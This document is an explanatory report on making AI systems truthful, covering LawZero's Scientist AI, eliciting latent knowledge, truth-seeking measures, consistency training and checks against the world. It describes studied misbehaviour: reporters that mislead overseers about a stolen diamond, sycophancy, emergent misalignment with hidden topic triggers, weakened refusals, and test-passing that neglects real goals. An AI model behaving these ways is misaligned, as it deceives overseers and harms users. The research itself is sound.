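LawZero's first step is to separate "someone claimed X" from "X" in the training data, which it calls contextualization. Measurements, computation outputs and proven statements go in as plain facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without saying whether this is true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claims, whereas the Scientist AI should mainly learn more about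 the people who make them.

A user can then ask either what a newspaper would say about a bridge or whether the bridge is open. To teach the model to answer the second kind of question, the training procedure makes it consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a source claims X. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favor facts over other explanations, because one fact can account for many reports by people who have never met. That is plausible for bridges but less clear for a popular misconception, where many reports share a cause other than the truth of what they say. Bengio and colleagues treat this expectation as a premise that experiments should test. They offer no guarantee that the model would find moral truths, if there are any.

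#### The posterior as a target

The training target is a posterior, the probability of a statement after one has updated a prior on the evidence. Suppose a bridge is open half of the time, and a website calls it open on 90% of the days when it is open and 20% of the days when it is closed. If the website calls it open today, the posterior probability that it is open is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

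The Scientist AI would start with a very broad prior over causal models of the world, one that favours simple models, and update it on the entire dataset. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements for the network to assess, a little like the steps of a proof. This should improve the answers and give people some reasoning to inspect.

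Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior and its answers do not depend on any preference about their effects. This differs from stating what one believes, since a network with too little computing power to approximate the posterior could still report its own estimates faithfully.

#### No feedback from the effects of answers

Developers must not use the effects of the predictor's published answers to adjust it or to choose between versions of it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, so if a newspaper prints a forecast and the concert sells out, the developers can add that outcome as an ordinary record to the data for a later run, but not the current one. Training therefore doesn't reward the predictor for making concerts sell out.

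The predictor must still account for the effects of its answers. It therefore learns to answer questions such as "If the newspaper printed *q*, what would the chance be?" For the concert, the right answer is 0.2 + 0.6*q*. A separate program, the scaffold, can then search for a value of *q* that would still be accurate after publication, which here is 50%.

For the bank, the scaffold would find 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues would have it choose among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which is presumably 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast about the future, which sounds more like 60%. All three forecasts would be true to the facts, so the choice has to rest on something other than accuracy.

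The predictor also has to answer such "if" questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. A newspaper prints only one forecast per concert, so there is no record of what would have happened after a different forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must make no difference to training. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line one step at a time, and the published forecast influences each step. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't steer the point to +5 from everywhere on the line, because any pull towards +5 on the right requires an equal pull towards −5 on the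 left. But it could steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore excludes only some goals, and they say it is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

#### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without its release. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With a hypothetical threshold of 0.5, for example, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds would rise by 0.70. LawZero also hopes to use the predictor to check the actions of other AI agents.

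### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training never quite reaches the posterior, so the finished network will make errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that these errors are unlikely to fit together into anything like a harmful plan. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment. Their theorem is that at every step of training,

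probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose we sort into narrow bands all the predictors that could result from setting a network's parameters at random, grouping those whose answers are, overall, about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad limits the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

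The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is the average dangerous share across the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each. No share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the probability can't either.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before training, at most one predictor in a billion in any band is dangerous, and that training can make dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common within a band. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

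The argument depends on both factors being small enough, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

#### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies per user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration with a made-up error rate, and their theorem does not assume independence.

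Dangerous predictors are rare only if errors are sufficiently independent, though. A predictor that has learned one false generalisation, such as that flattery never hurts anybody, might approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band had learned it, about 1% of them would be dangerous. Neural networks get many answers right by learning general patterns, so one wrong pattern can produce many wrong answers. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective hardly penalises.

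Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to give a minimum weight to questions about safety. A mistake as broad as the one about flattery should then move the predictor further from the posterior, which makes training more likely to correct it. But this works only if the posterior is accurate about flattery.

#### Whether training favours them

The case for a small C_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards harm. Training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if the features that make a predictor accurate also tended to make it dangerous. Consequence invariance removes an obvious reason to expect a large C_bad, but it doesn't imply a small one. The theorem assumes only that some finite limit exists.

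Readers who doubt this can fall back on a weaker result that needs no assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior. Deploying the predictor is then safe if deploying the posterior behind the guardrail would be safe. That condition is another assumption, and it may not hold because small risks can add up. Fifty answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 could together raise its probability from 0.01% to about 1.5%, even if the guardrail was right to pass each one.

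### What the safety argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues define safety by the posterior probability of harm rather than by actual harm. If nothing in the data suggests that a new drug is poisonous, that probability will be low, so the guardrail may allow the drug to be recommended. The predictor will not count as dangerous even if patients die. The theorem therefore covers predictors whose errors serve a hidden goal, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

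It doesn't cover misuse either, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. A predictor without goals would lack the usual reasons to seek power, but a company could connect it to a program that has goals, and good predictions would make that program more effective. Bengio and colleagues also leave out interactions between several predictors, and they assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the posterior towards harm.

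Somebody must also specify what counts as harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, a specification that could withstand a system trying hard to get around it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. Their proposal needs only an imperfect specification, because training does not push the predictor to find its loopholes, though an agent constrained by the guardrail might well look for them.

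The network could also have beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves this problem, which is closely related to the difficulty of training a model on questions whose answers people cannot check.

The case for the Scientist AI is so far theoretical. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and it reports no experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

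Experiments could test parts of the argument before a full system exists. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data and see whether it separates what is true from what people say. They could also train many small predictors, group them by how well they do on the training objective, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, since the search might have missed some. If something that influences training, such as the size of a network's updates, predicted which networks were dangerous, that would be a reason to think C_bad is large.

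## Experiments that train models towards truth or falsehood

Researchers have trained ordinary language models to be more or less truthful and measured what else changed. Most such training needs labels that mark each statement as true or false. People usually supply these labels, so a model may learn to predict what people would believe instead of what is true.

### What a model learns from people's labels

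*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The videos may look the same, but the AI must in some sense represent the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The challenge is to get the AI to report what it represents.

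The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would answer every training case correctly, so they would get the same score. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts into words whatever the AI has worked out about the diamond. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when a thief fools the camera, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

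Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose the video fools people in 100 of 10,000 training cases. The direct translator's answers will differ from the labels in those 100 cases, while the human simulator's will match every label, so training favours the simulator. Penalties for wrong answers don't help, since somebody has to decide which answers are wrong. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, imagines someone asking such a model for an important superintelligent insight. The model blames all problems on the questioner's outgroup, because that is the answer he is most likely to believe.

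More cameras and careful labellers would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool them all. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, later ran a contest for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of cases with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn that reward by responding to an irrelevant difference that the camera doesn't show.

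Training might still not produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural way to answer, and experiments can test whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise true comparisons between numbers. They then applied it, along with several methods that use no labels, to comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. The comments' accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning, but when the researchers asked for accuracy, nearly every method still sorted them more by political leaning. On school maths problems, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy if the prompt mentioned a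 character who agreed with one of the solutions.

The methods were fairly simple, and the researchers did not try fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset). But the results show that a model can represent something else more prominently than truth, and that a method designed to detect truth may detect that instead.

### Training models to inquire well

Developers could also reward good inquiry, which matters most where nobody has reliable labels. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a series of posts based on a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tries to measure inquiry and train for it. The main post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, describes truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it absorbed in training.

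Its example is a chatbot in 1543 that learned mostly from church texts. A clergyman asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the chatbot thinks Copernicus is probably right but says he is wrong to avoid angering the clergyman, it is dishonest. If it says he is wrong because the Pope does, it is honest but not truth-seeking. A truth-seeking chatbot would notice that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and consider how well Copernicus's theory predicts new observations.

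A model shouldn't challenge all its beliefs all the time, though. We could only check whether its changes of mind are towards the truth if we had a test of truth, and the questions at issue lack one. The post therefore lists seven ways to fail and looks for a way to measure each.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion, avoiding unwelcome conclusions, or repeating common wisdom | Another language model judges the answer with the help of a debate |
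| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's initial opinion predicts how its opinion will change |
| Sycophancy while reasoning | Whether the model reasons worse after the user has supported a wrong answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Vagueness | Whether the answer helps another model to predict facts such as search results |

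The measure of vagueness failed, and the others have had only initial validation. The debate judge's verdicts on difficult conceptual questions correlated at 0.595 with human verdicts. The post compares this with the agreement between two panels of reviewers at a 2021 conference, which it gives as 5.8, presumably meaning 0.58. It is unclear whether the judge would remain reliable if developers trained a model to get favourable verdicts from it.

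The measure of confirmation bias is the most elegant because it needs no labels. Suppose a model gives one claim a probability of 80% and another 20%, reasons about them, and ends up at 90% and 10%. If it regularly becomes more extreme like this, anyone who knows its initial opinion can predict the change, and a rational reasoner would have made that change already. The measure only detects predictable changes, so a model that never changed its mind would also pass. *Martingale Score* (2025) found that models became predictably more extreme across the models and prompts it tested, at least when they reasoned step by step. This pattern was stronger on contentious questions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView than in forecasting, and it tended to go with worse Brier scores.

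The researchers tried three main ways to improve inquiry. For questions that events eventually settle, they rewarded forecasts by their Brier score. This improved forecasting more than training on example answers did. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

For questions whose answers nobody can grade, they listed the considerations in a person's answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If the person raises five considerations and the model mentions four, it scores 0.8, whatever else it adds and whatever it concludes. A mediocre human answer can therefore still be useful for training. The model improved greatly, even on unfamiliar subjects and other measures, because it learned to use much longer reasoning. It became better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at weighing them. The reward also doesn't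 depend on whether a consideration is true, so a model might score well by listing everything anyone could say.

The third method makes a model's answers consistent with each other. The model answers a set of questions, then repeatedly rewrites each answer while looking at the others. This mainly made the model less inclined to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

Improvements on one measure rarely carried over to others. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time, and it never made forecasts more accurate. The only two clear successes were that training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion about them, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. Coverage training followed by Brier training also worked poorly, although one might expect a model to benefit from learning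 to find considerations before learning to weigh them.

The researchers also compared system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Across prompts, accuracy in forecasting had zero correlation with accuracy in reviewing academic papers. This means that a prompt that helps with forecasts need not help with reviews. Models that forecast well might still review well, because each data point was a prompt's average over about ten models.

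Many of these models are old. The debate judge compared models from before mid-2024. Eight models in a forecasting comparison had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a crowd of people scored 0.15. The post says the study "shouldn't be seen as conclusive", and much more capable models might transfer what they learn better. Still, a developer who trains for one kind of good inquiry can't assume she will get the others.

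### Training on consistency alone

Consistency deserves a closer look because it seems to offer a way around the problem of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label statements as true or false with no correct labels to learn from. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the labels with the highest score, where

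score = *α* × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. To measure the first part, they add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the labels.

Suppose the statements are "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13", "9 + 4 = 13" and "9 + 4 = 12". If all four are labelled correctly, a model that sees any three of the labels can easily predict the fourth. Labelling both sums as equal to 13 would also be consistent, but a model that has read a lot of arithmetic would find those labels harder to predict. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with an early mistake.

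Wen and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on the model's own labels did about as well as training on the correct ones. When the model had to guess which of two blog posts was by a man, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators, so a model that merely simulated the annotators would have done much worse. They also used the method to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as a version trained on human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on maths and coding.

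Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this works. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …,

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In their example, a model has to say which sauces someone uses. It gives a probability of 30% to mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and 17.5% to each of four combinations of other sauces. On burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both has a coherence of −1.74, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips has −2.51. Considering the questions together changes the answer.

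In the same way, a false answer that looks plausible on its own may fit badly with other things the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, measuring coherence with the model closest to the source of the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. In practice, that means using a model with a lot of training. They caution that the method with the best guarantee may not give the best results in typical cases.

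In one experiment, a small Llama model answered GSM8K problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9% across runs, but a developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop. The model's maker reports 44.4% accuracy with different prompts, so the method probably drew out an ability the model already had.

Consistency cannot detect an error that all of a model's sources share. Suppose every document the model has read gives the same year for a treaty. The documents could be identical in a world where that year is right and a world where it is wrong. The search would then run on the same probabilities in both worlds, so it would give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them. The two vaults whose cameras show identical videos present the same difficulty.

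Qiu and colleagues reply that a model's training rules out most coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, and that false ideologies have usually come into conflict with new observations. That is reasonable, but consistency training alone supplies no new observations. The wrong year is an error under the correspondence theory of truth, though a coherence theorist might not count it as one.

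Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested shared errors directly by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give 50% of the relevant probability to the correct solution. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, though smaller models didn't favour correct solutions. When all errors followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, falling below 50% because the solutions differed in length. With one false rule of another kind, the figure was 55.6%, and Krestnikov doesn't know why. But these results show that a model doesn't always give a correct solution more probability than a consistently false one.

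This counts against a bolder claim by Qiu and colleagues, who say that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to advanced maths problems, and others that were "incorrect but convincing". A tiny model gave the deceptive solutions a higher probability when it judged them directly, but the honest ones did better when it measured how well the solutions to related problems fitted together. This is a promising way for a weak model to detect deception by a stronger one. But GPT-5 was not trying to make its deceptions consistent with each other, and a deceiver who used one false rule throughout might avoid detection.

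Consistency can also lead a model to the wrong concept. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems, since nothing connects the sun with good poetry. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and found that methods without labels were roughly as confident about the politics as the maths. They worry that such failures may go unnoticed, because people will use these methods mainly where nobody can check the answers.

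### When greater truthfulness weakens refusals

Even if developers can make a model more truthful, the change may affect its other behaviour. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that made the model hallucinate more. They then pushed the activity the opposite way and measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

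| Strength of the push towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A gentle push did little harm but improved accuracy only slightly. The strongest push nearly doubled accuracy, but the model then answered most of the harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues traced this to attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed to both hallucinations and refusals. When they interfered with 20 of these heads, refusals broke down.

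A strong push in any direction might reduce refusals, and the table has no comparison with a random push of the same strength. A model that refuses less is also not necessarily more truthful. The paper's example of a truthful answer to a question about race and crime gives rates for six groups, and every rate ends in 44.6 or 44.9, so the rates are probably made up.

The trade-off also seems avoidable. Mahmoud and colleagues identified internal features involved in refusal and removed from each training update the part that would have changed them. After fine-tuning this way on common-sense questions, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.58% of AdvBench requests, compared with 9.23% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test with factual questions, the method slightly improved the model's TruthfulQA score. The danger is therefore mainly for developers who measure only how training changes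 truthfulness.

### What training on falsehoods does to a model

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow domain can make it misbehave in unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), others have produced it by training models on incorrect medical advice, and on examples of a model cheating to get a reward.

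Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt the popular explanation that the model learns to play an evil character. They found that a model's answers tended to be more evil when its representation of the question was closer to that of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. If they are right, the effect is broad but depends on what the training data looked like.

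These experiments are only indirect evidence about falsehood, because insecure code is not a false statement and bad medical advice is harmful as well as false. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) separates falsehood from harm better by fine-tuning models on pairs of datasets that are identical except for one flipped fact. Models that learned the false version gave concerning answers to unrelated questions more often than before, but models that learned the true version did not. Misalignment was worse the less a model believed what it was taught. The way the training text framed a false fact also affected how much misalignment that fact caused, and it caused more when the model still believed the truth afterwards.

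This is good evidence for part of Musk's argument. Forcing a model to assert what it disbelieves can apparently make it worse in general, not just wrong about one subject. But the harm seems to come from the gap between what the model says and what it believes, so the finding supports honesty more than truth. A developer who convinced the model of the falsehood would apparently cause less misalignment, which is the loophole Evans and colleagues saw in honesty. Models that learned the true version didn't become safer than they had been, so nothing here suggests that valuing truth would produce good values.

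How developers ask for falsehoods also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on obvious lies with an instruction that presented the lying as acceptable. This prevented misalignment on the usual test questions, but the misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the instruction, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. In Musk's example, HAL is ordered to conceal something, which is different from being trained on thousands of wrong answers, and these experiments don't show that a single such order would have the same effect.

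### Whether good data reverses the damage

Good data may not fully repair a model that bad data has corrupted. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then did well on standard tests, but they could still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

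Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, under 1% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for Python formatting. The good data hid most of the problem without removing it, though it still made the models safer in ordinary use.

However, the good conversations did not include corrections to the insecure code. A more direct test would train a model on a falsehood, then on the matching truth, and check whether prompts that resemble the false training data still bring out misalignment. The paired datasets in *Knowingly Wrong* would suit this test well.

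Another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments shows that a test of truthfulness can miss misalignment that appears only when a particular topic comes up. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the person said they were bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which they ran without any mention of fish or the sea.

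## Ways of checking an output against the world

All the training described so far ends before the model answers anyone. If a bridge closes a week later, the model stays the same, and its answers will still describe the bridge as open. Catching the mistake depends on something outside the model, such as a search engine, a traffic camera or a driver who reports the closure.

Reynolds builds an account of error correction on this. In his view, the correspondence theory sets the target, but an error gets caught only where there is a live route from the fact to the output, meaning something that can convey information about the fact in time to change the answer. He therefore assesses a model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers used for a particular task, and calls the whole an arrangement.

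His main example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might produce it with a calibrated assay, a chemical measurement that technicians regularly check against known quantities. A language model might produce the same sentence because numbers like 3.2 are common in laboratory reports. The truth condition is the same in both cases, and the model may happen to be right. But if the sample had contained 9 mg, the assay would have shown about 9, and the model would still have written 3.2.

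The laboratory can also discover its own mistakes. If its machine reads 5.4 mg on a reference sample that contains exactly 5.0 mg, the technician knows that the machine reads 8% too high and that the other sample really contains about 3.0 mg.

A model trained only on text still has some indirect connection to the facts. Much of its training text comes from people who had measured things and corrected their errors, and some effect of those corrections survives in what the model writes. This works well for the melting point of lead, which appears in thousands of books, but not for a sample that arrived this morning. It also depends on whether the writers were trying to be accurate. Propaganda leaves patterns in text that last as long as those left by measurement, but its writers revised it to persuade people.

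### What it takes to correct an error

Reynolds uses the term "corrective control" for an arrangement's ability to detect and repair new errors, and thinks it has five requirements. Information about the fact has to reach the arrangement, and something has to register that the output doesn't fit it. The check must not repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. The mismatch has to be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the change has to come in time. If a thermometer has an excellent separate monitor but everyone ignores its alarms, only the last requirement is unmet, but the thermometer still goes uncorrected.

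Developers can easily underrate how much a checker's independence from the model matters. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and a developer can choose between two checkers that are each 90% accurate. The first checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, so it passes 10 of the false answers and wrongly rejects 90 true ones. The second is closely related to the model and makes most of the same mistakes, so it passes 80 of the false answers and wrongly rejects 20 true ones.

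Corrective control can also end sooner than people expect. If a user corrects a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations, the next user gets the old mistake. An automatic arithmetic checker used in training corrects a model's errors only until the training ends. The finished model may be very good at arithmetic, but it cannot tell whether somebody entered today's sales figures correctly.

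Most of Reynolds's predictions are untested. His central prediction is that an extra route should help only with questions that need it. He proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions, one about what the guidelines recommend and one about the current state of a particular patient. Search should mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool with the patient questions. If search helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between routes. So far he has run the planned analysis only on simulated data, which can't show how real systems behave.

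Even a positive result would not clearly favour his theory. He acknowledges that the same prediction follows from a simpler theory, on which systems do better when they have the relevant information. To improve on that theory, his would have to better predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks, or better help developers choose between tools. The basic point does not depend on such evidence, since a fact that never reaches a system cannot correct it.

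### Six routes compared

The table lists the main ways to check an output against the world, starting with the most conclusive. Even a conclusive check may cover very little of what the user wanted to know.

| Route | What it certifies | Delay and cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A formal statement follows from stated assumptions | Days to years to write; a computer does the checking | The statement or the assumptions do not fit the real system |
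| Running code | The program behaved this way on these inputs and this machine | Usually seconds to hours; cheap | Other inputs behave differently, or the tests miss what users need |
| Measurement and experiment | A quantity had roughly this value in this sample or trial | Minutes to years; needs equipment and staff | The instrument drifts, or the sample is mixed up or untypical |
| Outcome of a forecast | The event did or did not happen | As long as the event takes; judging skill takes many events | Luck hides skill, or the forecast changes the event |
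| Retrieved document | The output agrees with the document | Seconds; very cheap | The document is wrong, out of date or about something else |
| Expert judgment | An informed person accepts the claim | Minutes to months; often expensive | The expert misremembers, shares a common mistake or cannot observe the fact |

### Proofs and running code

A computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the proof in 11 days, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. Mathematicians had needed months to verify the first proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, though it is only 129 pages long.

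Someone still has to read the statement that the 13 million lines prove and check that it is Fermat's, though nobody needs to read the lines themselves. This is easy for a theorem about whole numbers, but even simple formal statements can mislead. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so it will certify that 1/0 = 0. The proof is valid, but a reader who took it to be about ordinary division would come to believe something false.

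The gap between statement and meaning is wider in software. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

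A proof can cover far more cases than such tests can. A 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 10²² years to test them all. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Until recently, few projects had enough labor to produce proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

But the theorems are narrow. They show, for example, that a test program that runs in a single thread on a RISC-V chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show how the library behaves with longer inputs or on the type of chip in most laptops, or whether it computes the right answer. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the chip, and a real chip can have a manufacturing fault.

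An AI could prove that the program in a drug pump never delivers more than 5 mg. But if a nurse loads a solution twice as concentrated as the program assumes, the patient gets up to 10 mg, even though the theorem about the program is still true. To check the dose, someone has to measure what comes out of the pump.

Running code is a weaker check than proof, but it is quick and shows what a program does on a real machine. A coding agent can write a function, run it, read the error message and try again. But passing the tests doesn't show that the program does everything it should, and a model that learns to pass them may neglect whatever they leave out.

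A successful run also doesn't show that the model understands why the program works. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models improve the way compilers translate programs and choose the settings for training runs. The models explained each change they proposed. Their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations when the models could observe little of what determined the result, but 30 points less often when they could observe more.

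The combined difference of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. There were also only two kinds of task, so something other than how much the models could observe might explain the difference. Still, the results are a warning about Musk's plan to train AI against reality, since engineers would have to test a rocket engine and separately check the AI's account of why it works.

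### Measurements and outcomes

A measurement is often the most direct way to get from a fact to an answer, but it establishes less than people tend to assume. If an assay finds 3.2 mg of lead in a flake of paint from one window frame, the other windows may have none. The assay also would not reveal that somebody had swapped two labels.

Giving an AI a camera does not necessarily let it measure anything. A photograph of paint shows its colour but not how much lead it contains. Reynolds therefore expects models that take images to get better at recognising objects, but generally not at tasks that need a calibrated instrument. These models can also describe objects that are not in the picture.

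We also shouldn't always trust an instrument over a person's judgment. Suppose an inspector judges by eye that a platform is level, but a calibrated gauge shows a slope. Most people would rightly trust the gauge, because its past readings have agreed with other instruments and revealed people's mistakes. But if it had shown a slope on every platform that week, it would be sensible to check the gauge.

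Some questions call for an experiment. A doctor can't tell whether a treatment works just because a patient recovered, since the patient might have recovered anyway. She needs to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. That can take years, and sometimes it would be wrong to withhold the treatment.

The eventual outcome reliably shows whether a forecast event happened, but it is a poor check on whether the stated probability was right. If an AI gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been as good as anyone could make it.

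It takes many events to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. Suppose that each of many independent events has a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by only 0.01 on average, and the worse one scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It takes about 340 events for the expected gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error. A developer can use past events to avoid the wait, but the outcomes may be in the model's training text. Neither more events nor past ones help if people act on the forecasts and change what happens, as in the bank run.

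### Documents and experts

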